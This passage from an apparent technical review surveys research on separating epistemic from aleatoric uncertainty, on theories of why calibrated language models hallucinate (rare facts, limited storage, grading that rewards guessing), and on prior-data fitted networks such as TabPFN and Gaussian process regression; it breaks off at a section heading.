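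A reply can be improbable because it is probably false or because there are many other ways to say the same thing. To separate these causes, the researchers measured the probability of each reply twice, first on its own and then after an identical reply, and divided the first probability by the second. Suppose the network assigns probability q to a digit being 6, and the grammar expresses this fact as "Sure, that's six" with probability r. The first probability is qr. The second is r, because the earlier reply has already revealed the digit. The ratio is q, the network's probability that the reply is true, which doesn't depend on the wording.

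For the 2,506th digit, which the network had not learned, most of the ratios were close to the proportion of the ten digits that fit the reply:

| Reply | Ratio | Proportion of digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| "That's an even number" | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| "Sure, that's six" | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The network may have leaned towards 6. For the 236th digit, which it had learned, "That's eight" had a ratio of 1.0.

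Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on pairs, the proportion of its replies that are statistical hallucinations, meaning replies the true process would never produce, is at most 1 minus the average ratio. The bound is exact when a reply is either impossible or has one fixed probability, as is roughly the case here. Otherwise the actual proportion is lower than the bound. For the coin of unknown bias, the ratio for heads is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, so the bound on the proportion of coins that can't land heads is 25%, although practically all of them can. The bound also treats the training answers as correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the people who supplied those answers also make.

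The researchers sampled 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits. When they grouped the replies by ratio, the proportion of false ones was generally slightly below the predicted limit. Filtering by the ratio gave a rate of false replies similar to or lower than filtering by the reply's probability, by its average probability per token, or by how many other sampled replies had the same meaning. The last method needed 10 or 120 samples per question and a rule for deciding which replies were equivalent.

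Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Ratios slightly above 1 usually came from true replies, but a few exceeded 10,000, and most of these extreme ratios came from false or malformed replies. The reply "That's spelled E two" had a ratio of about 4,900 because the network had sampled an improbable mistake and then assigned it an even lower probability as a second reply. Keeping only the highest ratios would have selected mostly such errors, so the researchers kept the replies with ratios closest to 1.

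### A path across the ice

In the gridworld task, Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a nine-square lake in which one square is unsafe. Crossing the lake earns 20 points and walking around it earns 19. The expert demonstrators always knew which square was unsafe and avoided it, but the network's input included its location in only half of the examples. A network that imitated the experts would cross at random when the location was hidden, because every crossing in its training data was safe.

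Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on pairs of expert paths with the same unsafe square. When the location of that square is hidden, a first path over a square shows that it is safe, which makes a second path over it more likely. The researchers rejected any path whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05. If all nine locations are equally likely, this should exclude every path that touches the lake. For at least one of the nine locations, the experts would never take such a path, so the bound limits its ratio to at most 8/9, or about 0.89.

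In the examples shown, the network rejected paths across the lake when the location was hidden and kept those that went around it. When the location was visible, the network crossed the lake as the experts did, though the filter occasionally rejected a safe path. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and do not report how often unsafe paths got through.

The way paths are paired determines which uncertainty counts as ignorance and which counts as chance. The two experts faced the same unsafe square, so uncertainty about its location counted as ignorance. If each path in a pair had come from a lake with its own unsafe square, the first path would have revealed nothing about the second, and the network would have treated the danger as chance. Johnson and colleagues regard this as a strength, because people can set the boundary between ignorance and chance through the data they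 collect.

### Photographs with many labels

The third test used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. The task was to predict the proportion of people who would choose each label. Johnson and colleagues tested convolutional networks, an older design for images, on 5,000 of the photographs. They compared each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error. The other methods trained on the same labels but treated the two labels for an image as separate examples.

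The researchers also made the task harder in two ways. First, they split each class at random into three subclasses, which added randomness but nothing new to learn about the image. Second, they scrambled the centre of every image with the same fixed rearrangement. This increased what the model did not know without adding randomness, because the original image could still be recovered in principle.

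| Version of the task | Pair-trained network: estimated / actual | Ensemble of eight: estimated / actual | Assuming one right label: estimated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.142 / 0.065 |
| Random subclasses | 0.032 / 0.028 | 0.007 / 0.027 | 0.574 / 0.034 |
| Scrambled centres | 0.280 / 0.286 | 0.028 / 0.289 | 0.354 / 0.314 |
| Both changes | 0.153 / 0.150 | 0.014 / 0.148 | 0.682 / 0.161 |

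The pair-trained network's estimates followed its actual error in all four versions. The ensemble's estimate was the same in the first and last rows, although its error nearly tripled. The method in the last column treats all uncertainty as ignorance, so its estimate quadrupled when the researchers added only chance. The table shows the better of the two pair-trained networks tested, which was as accurate as the ensemble (94.9%). The first and last rows average eight training runs, but the middle two come from one run each.

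The pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variance estimates, so the researchers penalized such estimates during training.

### Where a second answer could come from

Ordinary text seldom contains two independent answers to the same question. People who reply in an online discussion have often read the earlier replies, and journalists copy from each other's articles. When answers are related in this way, the first would help even a model that knew the true probabilities to predict the second, so the method would measure ignorance where there was none. The test that puts an answer in the prompt does not need paired training data, but it has no comparable guarantee.

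Some outcomes can be observed only once. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a patient's health outcome. They show that if a model can't tell certain X-rays apart and each has only one label, no method can determine whether the scans are ambiguous or a mix of clear positives and clear negatives. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan would reveal which is the case, because the doctors would sometimes disagree about ambiguous scans but never about clear ones.

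Repeated answers are available when several people label the same item, or when a small model learns from a larger one, because the larger model can answer a question any number of times. In the second case, the variance measures how well the small model has learned the larger model's answers, including the wrong ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning large models, but their language experiment used only the small transformer and the artificial grammar. Their method also doesn't detect inputs unlike the training data. In the test with the oscillating probability, the pair-trained network was overconfident outside the range of its training data.

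### More than two answers

Two answers per question determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but not their full distribution. Suppose the true probability of "yes" in one group is 0.25 for half of the questions and 0.75 for the rest. In another group, it is 0.5 for three-quarters of the questions, 1 for an eighth, and 0 for an eighth. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, so the probability of two "yes" answers is 0.3125 in both. But "yes" is impossible for an eighth of the questions in the second group and for none in the first. Three answers per question can't distinguish the groups either, but four can, because the probability of four "yes" answers is 0.160 in the first group and 0.172 in the second.

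Ahdritz and colleagues generalized second-order calibration to cover such cases. Their models output a distribution over possible true probabilities. A model has higher-order calibration if the true probabilities for all inputs that receive the same output follow that output distribution. The exact posterior for a coin's bias meets this requirement when the coins' biases are drawn from the stated prior.

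Under higher-order calibration, a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average for the inputs it groups together. This holds whatever the true distribution is, whereas the usual justification for Bayesian methods assumes that the model can represent the truth. With k answers per input, researchers can check an approximate version, which determines the first k moments (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ). Two answers are enough to measure uncertainty by variance, but entropy depends on the whole distribution. The approximation error shrinks as 1/√k. For yes-or-no questions, a model that fits the distribution of 100 answers perfectly is within 0.05 of the full distribution of true probabilities, on average.

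A model trained on single answers can also gain this kind of calibration after training. Researchers group inputs by the model's prediction, collect k answers for each input in a sample, and record how often each combination of answers occurs in each group. A bound proved by Ahdritz and colleagues implies that about 1,000 yes-or-no questions with two answers each are enough to estimate one group's distribution to within 0.1 on their distance measure, with 95% confidence. For questions with ten possible answers, about 8,000 are enough.

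### Deciding when to ask for help

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, used this method to decide whether a cheap model should answer a question, pass it to a stronger model or abstain. Passing it on removes the loss due to ignorance but not the loss due to chance. Suppose the cheap model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, asking the stronger model costs 0.3 bits, and abstaining costs 0.8 bits. The expected costs are then:

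| | Answer | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip questions | 1 | 1.3 | **0.8** |
| Fixed answers the cheap model doesn't know | 1 | **0.3** | 0.8 |

A system that used only the cheap model's total uncertainty would have to treat both kinds of question alike.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, including the oscillating function from Johnson and colleagues. They trained a small network on 10,000 inputs with one label each, then used 5,000 more inputs with 100 labels each for higher-order calibration. On the oscillating function, their method chose which questions to pass on much better than total uncertainty did, even after they calibrated the network in the ordinary way. A separate model trained to predict the avoidable loss often did as well or better, but it needed retraining whenever the loss function changed.

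On a second artificial function, total uncertainty worked almost as well, because the network's predictions were close to 0.5 mainly where it was missing the most information. Peale and colleagues found the same on real data, using CIFAR-10H and two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and ChaosNLI, in which people judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Separating ignorance from chance helped little once the models had ordinary calibration, because the groups with the most total loss also tended to have the most loss due to chance. The method did much better than total uncertainty for uncalibrated models, but most of that gain came from correcting their miscalibration.

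SNLI has only five labels per sentence pair, which may have blurred the distinction. The researchers treated the label frequencies as the true probabilities, which they note biases the estimates when there are few labels. For squared error, using five labels makes the estimate of the part due to chance a fifth too low on average, and the method counts the difference as ignorance. The small number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since ChaosNLI has 100 per pair and showed the same pattern.

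Peale and colleagues suspect that the training process or their way of grouping inputs produced the correlation. Grouping clearly mattered on a third artificial function, where the best possible choices were better with ten groups based on the input than with 30 based on the network's prediction. On the real datasets, they grouped examples only by the predicted class and the model's confidence in it, so grouping by other features, such as an image's blurriness, might still reveal a difference.

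## Synthetic facts: how calibrated models come to state falsehoods

Johnson and colleagues' network made false statements about digits of π that it had not learned, even though its probabilities for those digits were roughly right. The same can happen when a language model completes a sentence about a stranger's birthday. If it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its uncertainty is exactly right, but a date sampled from these probabilities is wrong 99.7% of the time. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. To study where they come from, researchers have trained models on artificial facts, such as invented biographies and random strings, that a network can only memorize.

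Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted a set of artificial biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li. Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. A biography has one sentence for each attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", and the sentences appear in random order. No attribute can be inferred from the others, and each sentence has several possible wordings. The researchers tested the network on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorized sentence.

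The experimenter knows how often each fact appeared in training. For a person who never appeared, the correct prediction assigns each attribute value a probability equal to its overall frequency. All uncertainty about these facts is epistemic, as it is for the fixed questions of Ahdritz and colleagues.

### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must make false statements at a certain rate, even if its training data are error-free. Their model generates statements without a prompt. It is calibrated if, for every z, the group of statements to which it assigns probability z has an average probability of z in real text. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and these group averages.

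The rate depends on how likely the next true statement is to express a fact that never appeared in training. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this probability from the training data alone. If we remove one training statement, the remaining data still contain its fact unless that fact appeared only once. The share of training statements whose fact appears only once therefore estimates the probability that the next statement will express a new fact.

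If this share is 20%, a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to statements outside the training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training statements would avoid falsehoods, but it would give zero probability to statements that make up 20% of real text, so its miscalibration would be at least 0.2.

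The full bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training statements and r is the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. Suppose there are 10,000 training statements, of which 2,000 (a share of 0.2) are facts seen once, and 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. For 99% confidence, the last term is 0.062 and the one before it is 0.003, so a perfectly calibrated model must make false statements at least 13.5% of the time. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05, the minimum falls to 8.5%, and if it is above 0.135, the bound is uninformative. With a million training statements and the same share of facts seen once, the minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is 19%.

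The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, and that the documents are all true and drawn independently from an unchanging source. Its most important assumption is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker bound that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, up to a fixed multiple of the average.

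The result therefore covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule, or the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day. It also does not explain why models invent references to published articles, since most articles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might explain those errors.

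### Varying the share of facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the three quantities in the bound vary together. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts many copies and most facts few. Changing the distribution's shape changed the share of facts seen exactly once.

Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item in a list from the item just before it. The lists came from the film database IMDb and contained an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and generated 10,000 more. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false lists rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A calibrated model's rate would have ended near 100%, but the models became less calibrated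 as the share rose.

Many of the false lists probably arose because a bigram model can join the first half of one true list to the second half of another. Models that use more of the preceding context hallucinated less, so the hallucination rate depends on both the type of model and the data.

To vary miscalibration separately, the researchers counted a random subset of the training lists twice. Doing this with 312 lists, about 6% of the data, halved the rate of false lists in some cases. Counting every list twice had no effect, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

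Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four pretrained transformers (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on samples of 10,000 artificial biographies. The share seen only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across samples. The models learned faster, hallucinated less and answered more questions correctly when this share was low.

In the main test of deliberate miscalibration, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. After 510 training steps, the researchers began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times. The smallest T5 model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, and its miscalibration rose. Its error rate on direct questions about people stayed near its level before the repeats began, while the error rate of a model trained without the repeats kept falling slowly.

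The effect depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place:

| | Repeated late in training | Repeated early in training | Repeated early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, small and large | Fewer false statements | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT-2, medium and large | More false statements | 8–10% fewer | Little or no change |

GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, and late repetition made it hallucinate more often. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only a minimum rate, but it shows that miscalibration reduces falsehoods only if the extra probability goes to true statements.

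The 40% reduction is also less useful than it sounds because it applies to text generated without a question, where a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by repeating one true biography. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. They also found that the numerical relationship between the three quantities varied widely between models, so they used the bound as a guide and did not test it as a precise formula.

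### A list that is too short

Limited memory can cause a model to state falsehoods even if it has seen every fact. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyses a model that must give the probability that a statement is true. It assumes that all the facts appear in training, that all other statements are false and that the model has learned as well as its memory allows.

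The problem resembles that of a club that must admit every guest on its list but can store only 7 bits per guest, much less than a name requires. The club has a numbered catalogue of admission rules, each of which admits a random 1/128 of all possible names. A given rule admits all n guests with probability (1/128)ⁿ, so the club must search about 128ⁿ, or 2⁷ⁿ, rules to find one that does. Writing down that rule's number takes 7n bits, or 7 per guest. The rule also admits about one stranger in 128, because the club chose it only for its effect on guests. Bloom filters, which programmers use to check quickly whether an item belongs to a set, likewise accept some items that don't belong.

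Guo and Li proved that when facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, the minimum memory any method needs per fact is the KL divergence, in bits, between the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and its distribution on falsehoods. This is a result in rate-distortion theory, which relates memory to unavoidable error. Under log loss, the best use of limited memory is to assign the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction q of the falsehoods, and zero confidence to the remaining falsehoods. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

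The best confidence depends on what share of the test statements are facts. If half are, it is 1/(1 + q).

| Memory per fact | Falsehoods accepted | Confidence in every accepted statement | Accepted out of ten million falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 67% | 5,000,000 |
| 2 bits | 1 in 4 | 80% | 2,500,000 |
| 7 bits | 1 in 128 | 99.2% | 78,125 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 99.9% | 9,766 |

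With 7 bits, 128 of every 129 statements that the model accepts in this test are true, so its 99.2% confidence is calibrated, though it assigns the same confidence to the falsehoods it accepts. Outside the test, facts are much rarer. If there are 10,000 facts and ten million plausible falsehoods, the model accepts nearly eight falsehoods for every fact.

A model that stored some facts perfectly and forgot the rest could keep only a small share of them, because telling a fact apart exactly from many similar falsehoods takes a lot of memory. In one of Guo and Li's experiments, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Recording exactly which strings they were would take about 58 bits per string, so a model limited to an average of 7 bits per string could store only about one string in nine this way.

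### Tests of the storage theory

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers from scratch to distinguish these strings from other random strings. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. As the theory predicts, they gave some false strings as much confidence as the true ones, although the scores formed smooth distributions rather than the two exact values in the theorem. When the training loss gave little weight to facts, the scores for both facts and falsehoods spread out. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks reached. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter.

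Giving more weight to facts in the loss raised the networks' confidence in the true strings but made them accept more false ones. It also reduced the information stored per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods during training.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model had to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs it had to reject had realistic publisher prefixes. In 12 training runs, the KL divergence was 14–22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not bring it measurably closer to that minimum.

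The fine-tuned model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, so a model with many parameters may still have little memory for a particular set of facts. The tests support the theory for models that judge whether statements are true. However, these models trained on labelled facts and falsehoods, whereas language models normally learn from unlabelled text. They also judged strings the researchers supplied and did not generate statements themselves.

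### Rare facts or limited storage

In the first explanation, the relevant fact is missing from the training data and the model cannot infer it, whereas in the second, the training data includes every fact but the model cannot store them precisely enough to separate them from all the falsehoods.

| | Facts too rare to infer | Limited storage |
|---|---|---|
| More memory | Does not lower the bound | Reduces false acceptances |
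| Repeating the facts in training | Lowers the share seen once | Helps only if the model uses more memory for them |
| "I don't know" for everything outside the training data | Prevents falsehoods but makes the model miscalibrated | The model cannot identify everything outside the training data |

The experiments of Miao and Kearns do not separate these explanations. A sample of 10,000 biographies where 99.8% appear once contains at least 9,980 different biographies. If 15.5% appear once, it contains at most 5,775, because each of the others appears at least twice. Lowering the share of facts seen once therefore also reduced the amount the models had to store. A better experiment would independently vary the number of different facts, how often each appears and the size of the network.

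*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the first explanation to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It relates generating true answers to classifying answers as valid or invalid. If a model's probabilities misclassify 10% of a test set that is half valid answers and half random errors, the model answers wrongly at least about 20% of the time, before corrections for miscalibration and the number of possible errors. Misclassification is unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern and do not appear in training.

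For such facts, the minimum error rate is again roughly the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, not counting replies of "I don't know". This guarantee requires more data than the earlier one. With 10,000 examples, its sampling term is 0.90, so a share of 0.2 gives no useful lower bound. With a million examples and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, a share of 0.2 implies that a calibrated model is wrong at least 7.7% of the time.

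The bound still holds when a model can say "I don't know", because a calibrated model has to answer about as often as its training text does. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that closely reproduce their training text. Later training can reduce hallucinations by making a model's output less like that text, but it often makes the model less calibrated.

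A model with limited storage can accept fewer falsehoods only if it also abstains on some facts or uses more memory. Guo and Li's theorem gives the exact tradeoff. With 7 bits per fact, a model that recognizes every fact accepts at least one falsehood in 128. If it can say "I don't know" to 10% of the facts, the best possible rate is one in 315. If it can do so for half of them, the rate is one in 65,536.

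To reach these rates, the model must use its memory differently from the start. In the log-loss solution, it gives the falsehoods it accepts exactly the same confidence as facts, so no later cut-off can separate them. A model that looks facts up in an external database avoids the problem because it doesn't have to store them in its weights.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations also persist because of how developers test their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a scale and may still rate "I don't know"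 below an answer that contains a falsehood.

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 50% sure expects to lose one point by guessing. Stating the rule matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation, and one model can then do well under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

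Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the grading rule affects whether a safeguard seems worth adopting. The safeguard had each model answer a question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. They tried it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced correct answers, so it looked harmful under ordinary grading.

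When the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. For a penalty of zero, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that ordinary grading can favour a model that hallucinates more. It does not show how much this incentive contributes to hallucination in released models, because the researchers did not train models under different grading rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

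Better grading also helps only if a model's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. A model that followed Guo and Li's log-loss solution exactly would have the same confidence in every statement it accepted, so a penalty for wrong answers would lead it to assert all of them or none.

### How knowledge and overconfidence develop together

Zucchet and colleagues measured this confidence as networks learned artificial biographies. Their standard network had 44 million parameters and trained on about 32 biographies for each of 64,000 people.

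The network learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value was, without linking values to people. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach using only these frequencies. Finally, it learned the facts about each person. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the network developed the attention patterns it needed to retrieve facts by name. A new network that started with the attention patterns of one that had finished this phase had no plateau. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, but slowed the learning of facts about the rarer people. Training on a subset of people first and adding the rest later gave much of the benefit of both uneven and equal frequencies. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. Training on only 83,000 of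 them would have given 63.3% across the whole population.

The network's predictions for strangers became worse as its knowledge grew. The researchers tested it on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Soon after the plateau ended, its loss on these people rose above that of the predictor that uses only overall frequencies. For example, suppose there are 100 equally common degree subjects. The correct prediction for a stranger gives each subject a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats. A network that gives one arbitrary subject 50% and divides the rest equally has an average loss of 5.2 nats.

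A likely reason for this overconfidence is that the network trained on the same people over and over, so training did not penalize confident predictions for unfamiliar names. Testing it on people it never saw in training is therefore a form of distribution shift. The Kalai–Vempala bound does not explain the overconfidence, because with about 32 biographies per person, almost nobody appeared only once.

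The network was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned. Its most likely answer had a lower probability on average, and its predictions had higher entropy. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are detectable to some extent across a population. They suggest that storing more people in the same network could make their names harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones and shrink this difference, but they leave the question to future work.

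Overconfidence also made it harder to teach the network new facts. Fine-tuning the network on new people made its accuracy on the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a simple network with no attention showed the same behaviour, so the new facts probably overwrote stored ones. More training on people the network had already seen, but only rarely, raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70% without causing a collapse.

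### What artificial facts leave out

A major difference from real text is that the attributes are independent. In real text, a person's university may offer a clue to where they live. Even a little structure makes inference possible. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) uses 2,000 fictional people who live in pairs. Samuel Yarrow's biography names Ada Dalewood as his housemate and gives the city, the street address and the year they moved in. A model could infer four of Ada's five attributes from his biography without ever seeing hers, so the number of times hers appeared would be a poor guide to what the model could predict about her.

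The type of fact also matters. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of four small chat models on questions about invented subjects, where any specific answer was a hallucination. How often a model hallucinated depended on the relation in the question, particularly on how well a linear formula could turn the model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. The Kalai–Vempala bound can treat different types of fact separately, but it has no term for this property.

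The biographies and random strings also contain no errors or outdated facts, and no two sources disagree. *HalluWorld* (Liu, 2026) uses artificial environments in which facts can change and sources can conflict. The strongest language models rarely made mistakes about information they could observe directly, but they had trouble tracking a situation over several steps and predicting the results of actions. Longer reasoning did not generally solve these problems. The theories of rare facts and limited storage do not explain these errors, because the models had the information they needed but failed to update or combine it correctly.

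Finally, it is hard to count how many facts appear only once in real text. The same fact can take many forms, and websites copy from one another, so the documents are not independent. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which changes the counts. Kalai and Vempala note that measuring a model's calibration over facts, rather than over individual tokens, may also be intractable because each fact has too many possible wordings. They suggest that the theory may be easier to test in artificial settings, where every fact has one standard wording.

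## Gaussian processes and tabular data: synthetic training used on real problems

Researchers trained the networks in the earlier sections on simulated data in order to study them. A prior-data fitted network also trains on simulated data, but people then use it to make predictions about real data. Müller and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. They choose a prior and simulate many datasets from it. For each dataset, the network receives some complete rows and the inputs of one more row, and it is trained with log loss to predict that row's output. By the log-loss theorem, the best possible network outputs the posterior predictive distribution.

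The procedure resembles the experiments on in-context linear regression, but the prior can be much broader. After training, the network uses in-context learning to handle a new dataset in one pass. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that, on a regression problem with a known exact answer, the 95% intervals from Müller and colleagues' network were virtually indistinguishable from the correct ones.

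### TabPFN

The best-known prior-data fitted network is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. It makes predictions from tables, such as patient records or house sales. The simulated tables it trains on come from randomly constructed structural causal models (*Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, 2026). In these models, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. For example, A might affect B and C, and C might affect D. A simulator can pick the functions at random, generate rows, and select one column as the one to predict.

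The first version of TabPFN handled only classification, on tables of up to 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' September 2026 technical report, *TabPFN-3.5*, describes the current version, which has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows. For a numerical output, it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of ranges, giving users a full distribution from which they can read an interval at any level. By default, it averages eight predictions, each from a different permutation of the table. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which scores the full predicted distribution.

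### Coverage on real tables

Early tests of such models mainly measured the accuracy of single predictions, and *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) notes that systematic tests of their predicted distributions are recent. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of calibration, using 160 real classification datasets and 81 real regression datasets. They gave each model half of each dataset's rows, up to 5,000, and tested it on the rest.

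For regression, they measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's intervals. A 90% interval should cover 90% of outcomes. Coverage can be good overall but poor for some kinds of row, so they also searched for the slice of each dataset with the worst coverage and measured that slice's coverage again on separate rows. The last column below adds the deviations of overall and worst-slice coverage from 90%. BART and XGBoost are established methods that combine many decision trees.

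| | Classification: median calibration error | Regression: median coverage error, overall plus worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.8 points | 5.6 points |
| TabPFN-3 | 2.0 points | 6.1 points |
| TabPFN v2 | 2.4 points | 5.5 points |
| BART | 4.5 points | 9.8 points |
| XGBoost, tuned | 2.9 points | 23.7 points |

TabPFN-3.5's overall coverage was close to 90%, and its coverage in the worst slice was only a little lower. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise. With 100 test rows, about the smallest number in the benchmark, the measured coverage of even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval would differ from 90% by 2.4 points on average. TabPFN's intervals were also narrower than BART's, so it did not achieve its coverage through overly wide intervals.

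Zhao and colleagues also applied nine standard corrections that use extra labelled rows to adjust the intervals. These improved BART's overall coverage but changed TabPFN's much less, and none reliably fixed coverage in the worst slices. A model's accuracy on a regression dataset poorly predicted its calibration on that dataset.

Smaller studies report mixed results. *Uncertainty-Guided Model Selection for Tabular Foundation Models in Biomolecule Efficacy Prediction* (2025) reports that on data about gene-silencing molecules, an earlier version of TabPFN had coverage close to the stated level at every level. But *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026), which presents a rival model, reports that the intervals from TabPFN's time-series version often covered too few outcomes.

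These intervals describe uncertainty about the next outcome. *TabMGP* instead estimated uncertainty about regression coefficients by applying predictive Monte Carlo to TabPFN. Nobody has confirmed that TabPFN meets the conditions the method requires. On a real dataset about concrete, its 95% intervals for seven coefficients had coverage between 83% and 96%, similar to the 81% to 96% from a standard Bayesian calculation.

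### Gaussian process regression

Researchers can use real tables to measure how often TabPFN's intervals contain the true value, but these tables don't provide the correct distribution for any single row. Gaussian process regression provides that distribution and allows much more flexible relationships than linear regression.

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The RBF kernel, for instance, is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs, so nearby inputs tend to have similar values. If each observation also has independent normal noise with variance σ², the posterior predictive distribution at a new input x is normal, with

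mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y is the list of observed outputs, k contains the kernel values between x and each training input, and G contains those between each pair of training inputs. If the kernel is the product x·x′, these formulas give linear regression with a normal prior on the weights.

Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. There is one training point, with output y, and its similarity to the new input is 0.8. Before the observation, the variance of the new output is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The observation reduces it by 0.8²/1.25 = 0.512, to about 0.74. The predicted mean is 0.8y/1.25 = 0.64y.

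| Similarity | Distance (RBF kernel) | Mean | Epistemic part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8y | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.64y | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.4y | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| Near 0 | Very large | Near 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

The observed value affects the mean but not the variance, because the formula treats the kernel and the noise level as known. Even an output of 5, which would be very unlikely under this prior, leaves the variance at 0.74. Far from any data, the prediction returns to the prior.

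### Computing the variance with attention

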